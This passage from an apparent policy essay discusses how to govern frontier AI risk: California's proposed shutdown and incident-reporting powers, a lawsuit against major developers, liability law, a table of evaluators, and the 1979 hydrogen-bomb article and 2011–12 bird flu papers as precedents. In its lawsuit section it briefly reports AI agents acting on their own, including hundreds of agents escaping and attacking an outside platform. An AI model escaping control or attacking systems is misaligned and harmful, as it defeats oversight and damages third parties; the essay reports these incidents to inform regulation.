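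Newsom's experts also preferred to give the state direct power in emergencies. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement, says that companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters, in a report republished by Lost Coast Outpost, explains that the state could use this power when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The experts want independent testing throughout training, development and use, and state limits on AI that designs its own successors. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

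A shutdown power of this kind is better suited to a runaway model than to a dispute about marginal risk. Nobody needs to ask whether another model could have done the same when a model is attacking a hospital's network. But if officials fear that criminals might one day use a model, they have time to hear the developer's argument, and an emergency order would prevent that.

Plaintiffs have already gone to court under existing laws. On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco to block further development of frontier AI (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on incidents in which AI agents acted on their own, including one in July when hundreds of OpenAI agents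 escaped and attacked an outside platform. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the following week over attacks by its agents. A court can investigate a past attack and trace it to one company's model much more easily than it can decide how many attacks a model will add to those that would happen anyway.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the best available form of liability for AI developers, but warns that the prospect of being sued discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks. A test that reveals a danger can become evidence against the company that ran it. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability inadequate by itself and calls for regulation in advance, by government or by "credibly neutral" outside experts.

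The table compares the candidates as they stood in early December 2026.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Five developers, by agreement | Specialist, but short of money | Weak; part of the department that issued the June order | About two weeks in recent cases | None itself, though its department has export controls |
| UK AISI | By agreement, and sometimes after US agencies | High | Good, apart from its need for access | Hours to months, depending on the test | None |
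| EU scientific panel | Through the Commission | Potentially high | Strong rules | Untested | Can only prompt the Commission to act |
| Private evaluators | Whatever developers allow | High at the best organisations | Mixed; developers usually choose them | Often days or weeks | None |
| Courts | Can order disclosure | Low without experts | High | Hours for a temporary order, months or years for a judgment | Full |

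### The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

A US court once had to decide whether publishing something dangerous would add to what was already public. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist with no access to secrets, had worked from encyclopaedias, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check a draft for accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication.

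In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March. The experts had disagreed about the baseline, meaning what was already publicly available. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had helped design the first nuclear weapons, stated for the government that the article's central ideas did not appear in the public literature. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, stated for the magazine that a competent scientist could get them from an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors.

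Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes the resources of a state. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country work faster, by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". This was a finding of marginal risk, measured in time saved. He then weighed the serious infringement of press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article against the possibility that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation. Because the second mistake would be so much worse, he thought even a small chance of harm was enough to justify stopping the article, as it would be under the cut-off formula C/(C + H).

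Secrecy made it harder to test the government's evidence. Much of it was confidential, as was part of the judge's reasoning. The magazine's lawyers could read the secret statements after getting security clearances, but couldn't discuss them with Morland or the editors, who had no clearance. So Morland, who knew best where each idea had come from, couldn't answer the claim that it was secret. A developer contesting a classified test today would have the same difficulty, although giving cleared lawyers and experts access would still be much better than giving no one access.

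Warren had suggested that a panel of mediators look for a version both sides could accept. The government was willing, but the magazine refused.

The baseline then changed during the case. In May a researcher working for the magazine's side found a detailed government report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake. They removed it and argued that an error didn't make the information public, and Warren kept the injunction in place. His decision raised the question of whether information counts as available if anyone could have found it but hardly anyone had. The same question now arises about rival AI models.

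On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the information in Morland's article. The letter was by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, and the case had encouraged people like him to look for the secret. The government dropped the case the day after the letter appeared, when the appeals court had heard the arguments but not ruled. The restrictions had lasted 192 days, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

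A court therefore imposed a restriction within days but was too slow to settle whether it was justified. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months or less, a similar case about an AI model could end the same way, because the release of a comparable model could make the judgment pointless.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Scientists judged the dispute over bird flu research. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

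The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Fouchier had already made part of the information public by describing his results at a conference in Malta that September, so the board was judging what the missing details would add.

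The proposal was hard to carry out because health officials and other flu researchers needed the details, for instance to watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and nobody had a system for sharing them only with people who needed them. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a delay. The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and new information, some of it secret. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

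The new evidence gave the board good reasons to reconsider. For example, the revised Fouchier paper made clear that ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died from it, although early reports had led many people to think they had. But one member, Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH, which had paid for the research and also ran the board, that the choice of speakers had given the board a one-sided picture. Outsiders could not easily tell how much members had been swayed by the evidence itself and how much by the choice of speakers. This is a reason to keep the staff who prepare a panel's evidence separate from anyone with a stake in the result.

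The experts understood the science much better than Warren could have understood bomb design, and they could judge the two papers separately. But they took more than three months to move from one recommendation to the other, and the journals were free to ignore both. The Dutch government went beyond advice. It insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*, and granted one in late April.

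The board could reverse its decision because it had first chosen to leave out details that the journals could still add later. The journals could not have withdrawn the details once they were published. An expert panel reviewing an open-weight model would be in the same position, so it could reasonably ask the developer to delay release while it gathered evidence.
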